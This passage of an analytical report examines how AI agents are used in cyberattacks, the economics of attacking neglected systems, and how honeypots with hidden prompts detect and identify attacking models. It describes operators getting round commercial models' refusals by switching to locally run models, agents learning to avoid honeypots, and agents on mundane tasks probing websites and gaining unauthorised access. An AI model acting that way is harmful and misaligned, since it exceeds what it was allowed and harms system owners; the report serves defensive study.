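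In Thailand, the agents selected 489 potential targets at 45 institutions. They then took data from three universities through SQL injection, a long-established attack in which a website passes an outsider's commands to its database. That is about 7% of the institutions, but the agents may not have attacked all 45. The Hacker News does not report their selection criteria, so it isn't clear whether their choices were better than a random sample of university websites.

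The agents also skipped targets that the operator would probably have wanted. They had instructions not to bother the operator, and they passed over a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope. A conventional scanner would have tried the base along with every other address on its list. Acronis attributes this to giving the agents too much autonomy.

Lagonsin (2026) explains in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* that the agents had separate jobs, such as managing infrastructure, scanning, writing reports and attacking, and that some were idle. Acronis describes them as a mesh whose members worked together. But the agents could not message each other, so the operator copied and pasted output from one to another, which limited the system to the operator's speed at those points.

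Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused to look for weaknesses or carry out attacks, so the operator had to use locally run models that had no safety training. Acronis found these models less effective and limited by a lack of computing power. They made frequent mistakes and produced more material than one person could easily review.

The agents' results at Taiwan's emergency services were uneven. They obtained dispatch records for seven Taipei districts, with times and street-level locations. They also found a fire-department platform where anyone could view patient data from 2018, including heart readings and ambulance video. Acronis's summary mentions stolen medical data, but The Hacker News points out that Acronis's detailed account of this platform says only that the data was exposed.

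The agents used a default password to log into a database at a company that supplies dispatch technology, and reached at least 18 tables. They tried to go further through a known flaw but failed. They also tried to guess passwords at the national fire agency, without success, and scanned fire-department systems in five cities, with no confirmed break-in. At the national disaster-response centre, a scanning tool reported a critical flaw that did not exist.

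### What the models added to conventional scanning

In all these campaigns, the attackers got in through familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords, pages without a login, and already published flaws. Software that doesn't use a model could have found many of the same weaknesses. The FortiGate operator and two of the operators who attacked Japan used models mostly to help write such software. Like BLMProbe's signatures, it can run on any number of hosts without calling the model again.

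An agent that reads a host's responses and decides what to try next needs model time for every host, but it can continue where a script would stop. UAT-10147's AI, for example, investigated why an attack had failed. Scripts produced the largest numbers in these campaigns. The password attempts opened more than 600 devices, while CyberStrikeAI's 44 agents tested 19 identifiable organisations. BOSSAI used agents against hundreds of organisations but gained data or access at only about ten.

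These differences may have little to do with the models. Someone who wants a particular ministry's files has no reason to break into 600 random firewalls, though BOSSAI's weak models may have limited it. A fair test would give a conventional scanner and an AI agent the same list of hosts, then count the break-ins and the hours of human work for each. None of the investigators had the data for this comparison, so it is unknown how many of the victims a capable operator would have reached without AI.

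The figures below count devices, web addresses or organisations, depending on the campaign, so they do not give comparable success rates.

| Campaign | Where the list came from | What the models did | Systems tried | Systems breached | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate | A scan for management pages | Wrote scripts and attack plans | Unclear | More than 600 devices | Patched and well-protected systems |
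| UAT-10147 | Unclear | Wrote and tested attack scripts; an agent attacked web servers | Unclear; about 170,000 addresses listed | Servers in five countries; one website with the agent | Servers that refused to store files |
| Japan, CyberStrikeAI | Unclear | Ran the whole process through 44 agents | At least 19 organisations | Unclear | Unclear |
| Japan, 24-day campaign | Unclear | Helped to plan and to write tools | Unclear | At least one server | Unclear |
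| Japan, six or more campaigns | Searches for exposed devices and servers | Helped to write tools | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| SecFlow | Target files of unclear origin | Ranked ways into each target and coordinated the attacks | Unclear | Three confirmed environments | A false success led to more than 27 failed tests |
| BOSSAI | Agents chose at least the Thai targets | Selected targets, scanned and attacked | Hundreds of organisations | Data or access at about ten organisations | Refusals, errors and skipped targets |

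## Whether neglected systems become worth attacking

Scan databases list many weak systems that nobody attacks. Most criminals want money, so they leave a poorly defended system alone if attacking it would cost more than it returns. AI agents could change this by lowering the cost, but the attacker would still need something to gain.

### Why most weak systems escape attack

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that an attacker who goes after a whole population has to make a profit on average, so the successes must pay for the failures. Knowing the name of someone's dog, for example, may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than that information is worth. The paper uses this argument to explain why most internet users seem to come through each year unharmed. That is hard to explain if attackers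 keep trying until something works, as security advice often assumes, and a system is therefore only as safe as its weakest point.

Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, had earlier divided attacks by how their costs grow. Scalable attacks, such as mass emails, cost little more when the number of targets doubles. Other attacks require work on each target, so their cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley calculated that the $2,800 needed to send 350 million emails would pay for reaching only 386 people by hand, at about $7.25 each. An attacker who works by hand therefore needs targets worth far more than average and has to recognise them in advance. Herley argues that this rules out the vast majority of users as targets for such attacks, however careless they are.

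By this definition, an agent that examines each host separately is not running a scalable attack, because the cost of the model grows with the number of hosts. The agent is still much cheaper than a person. At $0.50 per host, $2,800 would cover 5,600 hosts. A script that a model writes once is closer to mass email, because running it on more hosts adds little cost.

Recognising valuable targets is itself a problem. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, describes it as a problem of false positives, which are targets that take effort to attack and return nothing. As profitable targets become rarer, the share of them that an attacker can pursue without losing money falls sharply.

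Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives the example of an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to be profitable when only one target in 10,000 is. The attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Few tests are that good. On the figures Herley cites, a mammogram is positive only about 14.5 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it, even after decades of work on the test.

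Scan data includes some details about a system, such as the product and version, and an agent can find more by reading a login page. But these details mostly indicate that a system is weak, and rarely reveal whether its owner has records worth selling or would pay a ransom.

### How models could make small targets pay

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will make it profitable to attack rare software and small victims. They calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. That cost depends only weakly on how many people use the software, because someone has to take the program apart and understand it either way. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier.

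Criminals study popular programs. Honest researchers do too, since small projects rarely pay for vulnerability reports or even have a security contact. Rarely used software has probably kept many simple flaws because nobody has looked for them. A model that is cheap to run doesn't need an expert's skill to find them.

To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, small programs that add features to the browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them, which the researchers checked by hand. The flaw was real in 19 cases, three of them high-severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw.

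They concluded that such attacks were probably not yet profitable. The average bounty for this type of flaw was $501 at companies with millions of users, and a flaw that affects fewer than 1,000 people is presumably worth much less. The $270 also excludes manual checking, which would have taken 27 hours at half an hour per report. An expert's time would have cost far more than the model.

Both costs have been falling. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini found passwords in emails more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price. Systems such as XBOW now confirm many of their findings automatically. But the extensions are an easier case than most exposed systems, because the model could read their source code, which makers of network devices often keep private, and nobody had to find the machines that ran them.

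Carlini and colleagues also expect models to help attackers make more money from each victim. Ransomware treats every victim the same way because tailoring each attack would take too much human work. A model could do some of that work by reading the victim's data. In half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a model found more than 600 passwords, with over 95% of its results correct. A conventional tool found about 300, with just under 70% correct. The model cost between $60 and $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool, so the extra passwords would have to be worth the added cost to the attacker.

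In another test, Claude received the same instructions for five web applications, which used four programming languages between them. It had to change each application to secretly record users' passwords. It made the change correctly in all five but failed to restart one. Writing a conventional program that could do this to any web application would be very hard.

Carlini and colleagues treat a model's errors as a minor problem for criminals. They argue that if 10% of attacks fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This is true when an attempt costs almost nothing, but less so when each attempt uses paid model time or a person has to check the result. In their own test, 65% of the model's reports were wrong. Herley's argument about false positives also applies to AI agents.

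### A worked example

A simple formula combines these costs. Attacking a product pays if

N(qsV − c) > F

N is the number of hosts that run the product, q is the share of those hosts that are weak, and s is the chance that an attack on a weak host succeeds. V is the return from each successful attack, minus the cost of turning access into money. The attacker spends c on checking each host and F on learning the product well enough to attack it.

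Suppose that 5% of hosts are weak, half of the attacks on them succeed, each success earns the attacker $500, and checking a host costs $0.50. The average host then brings in 0.05 × 0.5 × $500 = $12.50, or $12 after the cost of the check. A product with 84 hosts would bring in $1,008 before the cost of learning the product, which is enough to cover $200 of model use but not $4,000 of an expert's time. A product with 25,000 hosts would bring in $300,000, which is enough to cover either cost.

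On these figures, a product needs at least 334 hosts for an expert to profit from attacking it, but only 17 if the attacker uses a model. Models would therefore newly put products with 17 to 333 hosts at risk. Together, 298 products with 84 hosts each have about as many hosts as the one with 25,000. Learning all 298 would cost an expert almost $1.2 million, about four times what they would yield. Using a model would reduce the cost to $59,600 and leave a profit of about $240,000.

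The result depends heavily on the invented figures. The table changes one figure at a time and shows the gain before subtracting the cost of learning the product.

| Change | Gain per host | 84 hosts | 25,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.00 | $1,008 | $300,000 |
| Only 1% of hosts are weak | $2.00 | $168 | $50,000 |
| A success returns $100 | $2.00 | $168 | $50,000 |
| A success returns $20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
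| Checking a host costs $15 | −$2.50 | −$210 | −$62,500 |

If only 1% of hosts are weak, attacking the small product no longer earns back even the $200 spent on model use, while attacking the large one is still easily profitable. The return from a small product is also less certain. With the original figures, an attacker would expect about two successes among the 84 hosts but would have a 12% chance of none.

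A large number of hosts doesn't help an attacker if almost none are exploitable. King found a component useful to the attack on only 76 of roughly 70,000 n8n servers. If those were the only exploitable servers and every attack on them succeeded, they would return $38,000, while checking all 70,000 would cost $35,000. The remaining $3,000 would pay for the model but not the expert.

In the last row of the table, the attacker sends an agent to every address on a list. At $15 per host, the attacker loses money on each one, so a longer list increases the loss. Running a cheap script first to select hosts avoids this only if the script selects them well.

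Published attack code spares both people and agents much of the work of learning a product. Models matter most where no such code exists or where it needs changes before it works.

Attackers can pass over a profitable product if another offers a better return. With a model, the product with 84 hosts costs $242 to learn and check and returns $1,050, about four times the outlay. The product with 25,000 hosts returns about 25 times the outlay, so attackers with limited time or money will choose it first. But Herley points out that mass attacks are easy to notice, so they attract competitors and push owners to improve their defences. If only 0.2% of the 25,000 hosts were still weak, the profit would disappear and the small product would be the better choice.

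### Common products at small organisations

Attackers already hit large numbers of small organisations that run common products, as the FortiGate campaign did by exploiting weak passwords. They can reuse what they learn about a product on many victims, so even a victim worth very little can be worth attacking.

Website software shows the same pattern. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that content management systems, which people use to build and edit websites, accounted for a third of the flaws that VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026. Most of these flaws were in plugins for WordPress, which runs many small organisations' sites. Some plugins may be rare, but an attacker who knows WordPress already knows much of what is needed to attack them, so learning a rare plugin takes less work than learning a rare industrial controller.

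Attackers can find and break into a veterinary clinic's file server without an AI model, so an agent that finds the server adds little to the danger of a break-in. An agent could add more danger afterwards by going through the clinic's files and judging which ones the owner would pay to recover. A person who has broken into 600 networks has no time to explore them all, and many victims may have escaped serious harm for that reason.

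Anthropic has seen agents do follow-up work at that speed, though against larger companies. After breaking into a software supplier, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took about 34 hours to collect more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let their holder into an account without a password, from over 40 corporate customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

### Rare products

There is much less evidence of attacks on products that few people run. The best-documented agent, described in Unit 42's report, dropped Langflow partly because it had found only 84 servers, much as a human criminal would have done. Trying the rest would have taken little effort, but the agent assumed that none was exploitable, and if that was right, the attack would have gained nothing however many servers there were.

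A case from November 2026 suggests the opposite. OpenEMR is free software for medical records, and its makers estimate that 100,000 medical providers use it. VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR flaws on 8 November and set up vulnerable copies of the software as decoys in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the first attacks arrived the next day. By 27 November the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks from 12 internet addresses. In under four minutes, one attacker took the database password and tested a way to keep control of the server.

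Baines describes a small number of attackers with "purpose-built (or AI-built) tools". They had evidently prepared within days for one specialised product instead of trying everything against every host. If a model helped build the tools, this would fit the idea that learning to attack such products now takes less effort. But Baines offers AI only as a possibility, and people can also build an attack quickly once they know where the flaw is.

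OpenEMR is also more specialised than rare. An attacker who learns it can look for victims among many thousands of medical practices, and medical records are useful for extortion. A product with a few dozen hosts and nothing especially valuable on them would be a better test.

Anthropic claims more broadly in its September 2026 report that with AI, "unique and obscure configurations are made clear and exploitable". In the formula's terms, this means that learning a system now takes far less effort. One of the report's cases supports this. An attacker used Claude to understand a software supplier's programming interfaces and login system, then took data from thousands of the supplier's customers. Such systems are often unique to one company, and a person would have needed time to work them out.

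But that supplier would have been worth a human attacker's time, because one break-in led to thousands of other organisations. So although the case is good evidence that a model can make an unfamiliar system easier to attack, it is poor evidence that attackers will bother with ones that have little on them. A scan database might contain 49 hosts that use a rare industrial protocol, and even an attacker who understood the protocol perfectly would need a way to profit from them.

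Attackers can have reasons other than money to study a rare product. The Russian espionage operation GTG-20006 stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. It learned the design, parts and suppliers, and details of an unannounced product. A single drone maker can matter more to a state at war than thousands of ordinary companies, so the formula is of little use for predicting whom such an attacker will choose.

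### The share of flaws that attackers use

VulnCheck's figures show no growth in the share of known flaws that attackers use, which would probably be growing if models were making many rare products worth learning. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. The share had been 2.7% in late 2023 and, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), 1.9% in the first half of 2025. In mid-November, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs* that it was still about 1.4%, even though more than 100,000 flaws had been published in 2026, over twice the total for 2025.

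The share of published flaws that attackers exploit fell mainly because people are publishing many more flaws. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws rose by 45% and the number of newly exploited ones by 10%. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the recent growth in publications to AI-assisted searches. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, reports the two counts separately instead of as a ratio, partly because more organisations can now issue official identifiers for flaws, which can increase publications without any change in what attackers do.

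The number of exploited flaws also rises if their share holds steady while the total grows. If VulnCheck's November figure covers the year to that point, about 1,400 flaws had been exploited (1.4% of 100,222), nearly three times the count for the first half.

Other counts differ on how fast exploitation is growing. Greig (2026) reports that Google's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, after 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two thirds in the monthly rate. Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly exploited flaws held roughly steady at 40 in a quarter, while the number of serious flaws published doubled from a year earlier to 8,539.

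Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly building exploits for high-risk flaws. This suggests that AI has so far helped attackers get more out of the most useful flaws, which is almost the opposite of expanding to neglected systems.

Garrity warns that it is too early to be sure, because attacks often begin months or years after a flaw becomes public. The median delay before VulnCheck lists a flaw as exploited has also shortened, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. A fairer comparison counts only flaws attacked within 31 days of becoming public. There were about 200 of these in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Attackers used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, so AI-found flaws were no more attractive than others.

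VulnCheck's share has two further limits as a measure of the long tail. It counts flaws, so a flaw exploited on one host counts as much as one exploited on 100,000. It also omits break-ins that don't exploit a flaw, such as those using weak or default passwords, and such break-ins are common among small organisations. The share is therefore better evidence about attacks on rare products than about attacks on small organisations.

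Evidence of attacks on rare products depends on someone monitoring for them. VulnCheck saw the attacks on OpenEMR because it had set up OpenEMR decoys. On 4 December, none of the OpenEMR flaws was on the US government's list of exploited flaws. Nobody runs decoys for every product with a few dozen hosts, so attacks on such products could increase without changing any of these counts much.

### Turning access into money

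The $500 return may be the least realistic figure in the worked example. Herley writes that turning access into money is "much more difficult than it looks". Banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer, so thieves need people who will accept the money and send it on in a way that banks can't reverse. Each of these people is useful only once or twice before the payments start to bounce, and the supply of such people limits bank theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

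Infected computers were worth even less. Herley cites prices of $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. If a success in the worked example returned 18 cents, the average host would bring in less than half a cent. The attacker would lose almost all of the 50 cents spent on each check, so only a scripted attack could make money at these prices.

These prices are from the early 2010s, and extortion has since become a bigger business. Carlini and colleagues note that Bitcoin made it easier to move illicit money. Criminals in Anthropic's report usually steal customer data directly and threaten to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and put it on a public website to increase the pressure. One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies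 they had broken into and extorted.

Small organisations hold less data that attackers could threaten to publish. A veterinary clinic, for example, might pay to recover its X-rays, but few people would pay to keep them secret.

Extortion also takes work after the break-in, and making victims easier to find doesn't reduce that work. In the worked example, 25,000 hosts produce 625 successes. If threatening and negotiating with each victim takes a person five hours, the total is 3,125 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. An attacker short of time would drop the victims least likely to pay much, which would again protect many small organisations. Agents may take over some of this work too.

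### Stolen computing power

A server with worthless files can still be worth attacking for its computing power, which the attacker can use or sell without asking the victim for anything. Attackers have long installed cryptocurrency miners, programs that use a machine's processors to earn digital money. The value depends on the hardware, since a heating controller has hardly any computing power and a server that runs AI models may have a great deal.

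AI servers can also hold access keys for commercial models, and the key's owner is charged each time someone uses it. Microsoft (2026) describes attacks on several kinds of AI software. In Kestra, a tool for automating tasks, attackers installed a cryptocurrency miner and then collected data. In RAGFlow, which lets models search an organisation's documents, attackers changed the program to capture newly entered access keys. Darktrace's *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* reports that an AI gateway, a server that passes requests to models, downloaded mining software and connected to a mining service a few minutes later.

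Thieves also resell access to models. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a January 2026 campaign that supplied an online marketplace called silver.inc. "LLMjacking" commonly means using someone else's language model without permission. Thieves can sell stolen keys in such a market, and a key's value doesn't depend on who the victim is.

Attackers can use some servers without breaking in. Ollama is a program that lets people run language models on their own machines, and Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 copies open to the internet in more than 130 countries. If the owner has set no login, anyone who finds the server can send it requests. In the worked example, only one host in 40 produced a success. If half of the 175,000 servers were usable and each usable one was worth $5 to an attacker, checking them all at $0.50 each would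 bring an average profit of $2 per host, or $350,000 in total.

Attackers are looking for such access on a large scale. GreyNoise, a company that runs honeypots, recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions against AI systems between October 2025 and January 2026. *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* (Arghire, 2026) reports that 80,469 of these, about 88%, belonged to one campaign that ran for 11 days from 28 December. The attackers looked for badly configured servers that would pass requests on to commercial models. They sent harmless questions, probably to identify the responding model without setting off an alarm.

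The number of sessions is a poor measure of the number of attackers, since the whole campaign came from two internet addresses. GreyNoise believes the campaign's operator was building a target list for a larger attack. Security researchers or bug hunters probably ran the other campaign it described. The searches also didn't need AI, since an ordinary script can send the same few questions to every address and record the responses.

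*Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that by October 2026 a malicious AI agent was searching for exposed language models to hijack and recruiting other agents for a cryptomining operation. A small owner's server is as useful to such an agent as a large company's if it has the same processors.

Attackers can also use hijacked models to attack other systems. On 19 March 2026, someone connected one of Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* honeypots, which posed as an open Ollama server, to HexStrike, an attack tool server with more than 150 security tools. On 12 June, Sysdig observed an attacker using exposed model capacity to direct an automated hacking tool. Attackers who work this way pay nothing for the model, so checking a host and learning a product both cost them less.

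In the worked example, free model use would make it profitable to attack a product with only a handful of hosts, if the stolen model were good enough to learn the product. That condition matters because models that fit on a private machine are generally weaker than the best commercial ones, as BOSSAI's operator found.

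## How to tell whether an AI chose the target

An attack on a neglected server is evidence that agents reach further than people only if an agent chose that server. A person may have named it, a script may have found it while sweeping a whole network, or an agent may have picked it from a scan database. Most observers can't tell these cases apart, because the server could receive identical requests in each one and they don't know what happened before the first request arrived.

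### What each observer can see

| Observer | What they see | What they learn about the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Scan database company | Searches, and the account that made them | The criteria, but not whether a person or a model set them |
| AI company | Prompts, tool calls and results on its own models | Usually who made the choice, if the attacker used its models throughout |
| Honeypot operator | Traffic to the decoy | That someone attacked, and sometimes that an agent did |
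| Investigator with the attacker's files | Target lists, instructions and session logs | Usually who made the choice, if the logs are complete |

A company such as Shodan or FOFA could see an account search for ten products and then narrow the search to one product in one country. Invented field names, a common mistake of language models, would hint that a model wrote the searches. But the company would receive the same searches if the account's owner had told the model which product and country to search for, so the searches alone can't show whether the model chose the target.

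An AI company can read the instructions given to its model, which is how Anthropic knew that people had named each organisation in the 2025 espionage campaign but had given only sectors to GTG-10007's reconnaissance loop. But the company can't see what happens outside its own service. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a policy report on detecting AI agents, describe a campaign against FortiGate devices that used a DeepSeek model for reconnaissance and Claude for assessing weaknesses and running attack tools. Anthropic could have watched Claude work on those devices without learning how they got onto the target list. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company sees the prompts.

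An attacker's own files can be even more informative. The log of the 7 May session contained the agent's reasons for dropping Langflow and choosing n8n, although Unit 42 could not rule out that a message from the operator was missing. A target list without a log, such as the one on UAT-10147's server, is much less useful because it doesn't show who or what compiled it.

Honeypots usually reveal the least about whether an AI chose the target, except for decoys that pose as AI servers. An attacker who uses such a decoy as a free language model sends it prompts, so the decoy's operator sees part of what an AI company would see. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* argues that few honeypots of this kind exist. It also treats every contact as "a data point from a real attacker", which is too broad, since GreyNoise believed that researchers or bug hunters were probably behind one of the campaigns its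 own AI decoys recorded.

### Honeypots built to recognise agents

One of the first honeypots for AI agents came from Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe decoys that offered SSH, a common service for remote login. They placed the decoys at ten addresses in various countries, gave some of them sensitive-looking domain names, and made sure that Shodan and Censys listed them.

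The decoys' banners, files and responses to commands contained hidden instructions for language models. An ordinary attack program ignores these instructions, but an agent reads them and may follow them. A person might follow them too, so Reworr and Volkov also measured response times. Their own test agents typically responded within 1.7 seconds, whereas a person needs several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary programs were just as fast, so timing could distinguish agents only from people.

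In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interactions and detected eight possible agents, about one per million interactions. One session responded to the hidden instructions but had gaps of more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought a person was probably typing.

The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows that the decoys had recorded 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents by December 2025. Three of the 14 had also passed the timing test. The 14 detections came from seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

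These results suggest that very few agents attacked the decoys directly and obeyed the hidden text. They are much weaker evidence about how many attackers used AI. If an agent wrote a script that contacted the decoy, the honeypot would have recorded an ordinary program. The share of interactions is also a poor guide to the share of attackers, because the busiest address on the dashboard made 156,368 attempts.

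daily.dev, a site that collects news for programmers, summarises a similar experiment with a web server as the decoy. Within hours, it received 58 requests over 19 minutes from a single exit point of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The researcher concluded that an agent was responsible, because the visitor switched between tools, picked out fake passwords hidden in the page and changed its approach partway through. That is a persuasive combination, but the requests came about 20 seconds apart on average, slow enough for a skilled person with a few scripts to have sent them.

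### Identifying the model behind an attack

More recent decoys also try to identify the model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built services that require something from visitors before releasing fake credentials. One might ask which model is connecting, as if this were a normal login step, or require a written reason for a change to the system. Models differ in how they write, so the defender can compare the text with samples from known models. Another decoy monitors how the software around the model behaves, for example when a response is slow.

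Pasquini and colleagues tested the decoys with 15 models and seven kinds of attack task. They identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs on the two decoys that collected both names and text, mostly because agents gave their own names. Using writing style alone, they identified the model in about half of the runs, compared with 7% by guessing. In a separate test with four agent programs, they identified the right program 92% of the time using the decoy that observes software behaviour.

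When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the share of runs in which the stated name was correct fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%.

They also tested hidden instructions like those in the 2024 honeypot. In 30 runs with five models, no agent gave its real name, but the agents sent 27 responses to the address in the instructions, so the method could still reveal that an agent was present. However, the instructions also exposed the decoy. In the 21 runs that the researchers could assess fairly, every agent recognised the text as an attempt to manipulate it, and 12 then called the host a trap.

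All the attackers in these tests were agents that the researchers had sent to the decoy, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well the decoys distinguish agents from people or identify who chose the target. A small deployment on the public internet has since recorded real attacks, including one from DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own agent software. Neither the model nor the software had been in the tests. A defender who knows both still can't tell whether the operator had typed in the decoy's address.

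Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026), Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues gave agents a mixed pool of hosts and a limited budget, and let them skip hosts that looked suspicious. With this policy, the agents used their budget effectively to break into hosts. Pasquini and colleagues cite another study in which an agent identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included clues to look for, and in 19% when it didn't. Honeypots are therefore least likely to record the agents that choose their targets most carefully.

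A researcher could get better evidence by listing a hundred decoys in scan databases, identical except for the product or apparent owner, and seeing which ones attract visitors that behave like agents. A clear pattern would reveal a preference, but it could be the operator's, passed on in the agent's instructions.

### Shadowserver's count of attack tools

Shadowserver now scans daily for exposed copies of 15 AI attack tools. They include ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, PentestGPT and Strix, all of which investigators have linked to real attacks. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 exposed copies on 23 November, nearly half of them in Asia and more than a third in North America. Some belong to security teams, which use the same tools for authorised tests.

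The total had been just under 3,700 the day before. Most of the increase came from one tool, PentestCode, whose count tripled to more than 600 in a day. ARTEX made up around 70% of the total on most days, with about 2,600 copies on 22 November.

Other counts of ARTEX differ widely. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported more than 1,400 on 9 November. In December, The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported 8,427 addresses, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the tool's removal from GitHub. The December total probably adds up addresses over several weeks, while Shadowserver counts what is online on a given day. An operator who moved between rented servers would appear several times in a running total.

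Shadowserver also compared the addresses of these tools with the traffic reaching its honeypots. Between 9 and 23 November, more than 80 of the 4,200 addresses, or about 2%, generated over 10,000 events. The other copies may have been idle, in authorised use, attacking through different addresses or attacking a fixed list of victims. An operator who gives the tool a list of Japanese companies has no reason to contact Shadowserver's honeypots, so the honeypots mainly record operators who sweep large parts of the internet.

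The events also may not be the work of an AI, because a machine that runs ARTEX can run an ordinary scanner too, and traffic from both would come from the same address.

### Traces inside victims' systems

Investigators who examine a victim's systems can see what an attacker did after breaking in. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), published on 24 November, gives Unit 42's findings on such cases and reports that the agents used standard tools but left "distinct operational traces". *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these traces included section headings and notes on the agent's reasoning inside its scripts. A person would seldom add either to a script they planned to use once.

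Unit 42 tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026 against organisations in government, logistics, hospitality, manufacturing, agriculture and education. In one, an agent ran about 800 different commands during 140 minutes of activity over two days, an average of one every 10.5 seconds, or faster if it repeated any. When a person was in control, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds.

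The agent was faster than the person but much slower than the 1.7 seconds typical of Reworr and Volkov's test agents, so their timing test might have classified it as human. Speed is an unreliable sign because it depends on the model, the task and how long each command takes.

In each of these campaigns, the attackers broke into a web application and installed a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on the server, before handing over to an agent. The victim was therefore already settled when the agent started work. The traces are good evidence that agents explored the victims' systems, and an agent may well have decided which machine to examine next, but they are no evidence that it picked the organisation.

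Notes inside a script are even weaker evidence on their own, because a person can run a script that a model wrote, as the FortiGate operator did.

In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues predicted that agents would be hard to recognise because they can vary their code and behaviour from one attack to the next. So far, Unit 42 and Google have both found recognisable traces, though a new model or a change to the agent software could remove them.

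### AI probing without a hostile operator

An AI agent looking for security flaws in a website may be working on a mundane task, even though the site's owner might reasonably assume that a criminal sent it. Transluce, a research group that studies AI systems, and the security company Corridor found such cases. Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, describes an agent whose task was to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s. When it ran into obstacles, it tested for security flaws as another way to get the records.

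*OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Transluce found agents probing data providers during routine tasks. Australia also disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during pre-release tests. Jack Cable, a co-founder of Corridor, told Axios that the hacks in Transluce's report were limited and rudimentary.

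In the divorce-records case, a person wanted the records, and the agent decided on its own to look for a weakness. The choice of target is therefore hard to attribute to the person or the AI alone. Neither selected the system because it was poorly protected or held something worth stealing. The victim could not tell this from its logs, because a criminal's agent could have sent the same requests. Any count of AI probing may therefore include agents whose users never asked for an attack.

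### What the public record leaves out

Much of the best evidence about target selection comes from attackers who left their own files open to the internet. If careless and careful operators were equally common, and investigators found the files of one in five careless operators but only one in 200 careful ones, about 98% of the known cases would involve careless operators. It is hard to say which way this skews the evidence. Careless operators may leave more decisions to their agents than careful ones, but they may also set the agents up badly, which would make the agents' choices look worse than they could be.

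AI companies add a different bias when they decide which cases to publish. An agent that ran most of an espionage campaign is more notable than a criminal who named one company and asked for help with a script. Nobody can calculate how often agents choose the targets unless a company also publishes how many ordinary cases it left out.

Security companies have products to sell, so they gain from making agents sound more autonomous or more dangerous than they are. The page with Dekel and Fakterman's report, for example, lists 15 of Palo Alto Networks' products and services above the findings. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and few independent researchers have comparable access to victims' systems. But details such as an agent's log or the order of events in an attack are more useful than the vendor's description of the threat, because readers can draw their own conclusions from them.

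The largest gap is in attacks that nobody reports. An agent that reads a thousand records in a scan database and rejects them all leaves no trace on those machines. If it tries some of them and fails, its requests are lost among the millions from ordinary scanners. If it succeeds and nobody notices, the victim never appears in a report. Researchers need to know which hosts agents rejected, as well as which ones they attacked, to work out how agents choose. The log of the 7 May session is valuable because it contains both.

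### Why more attacks don't prove AI selection

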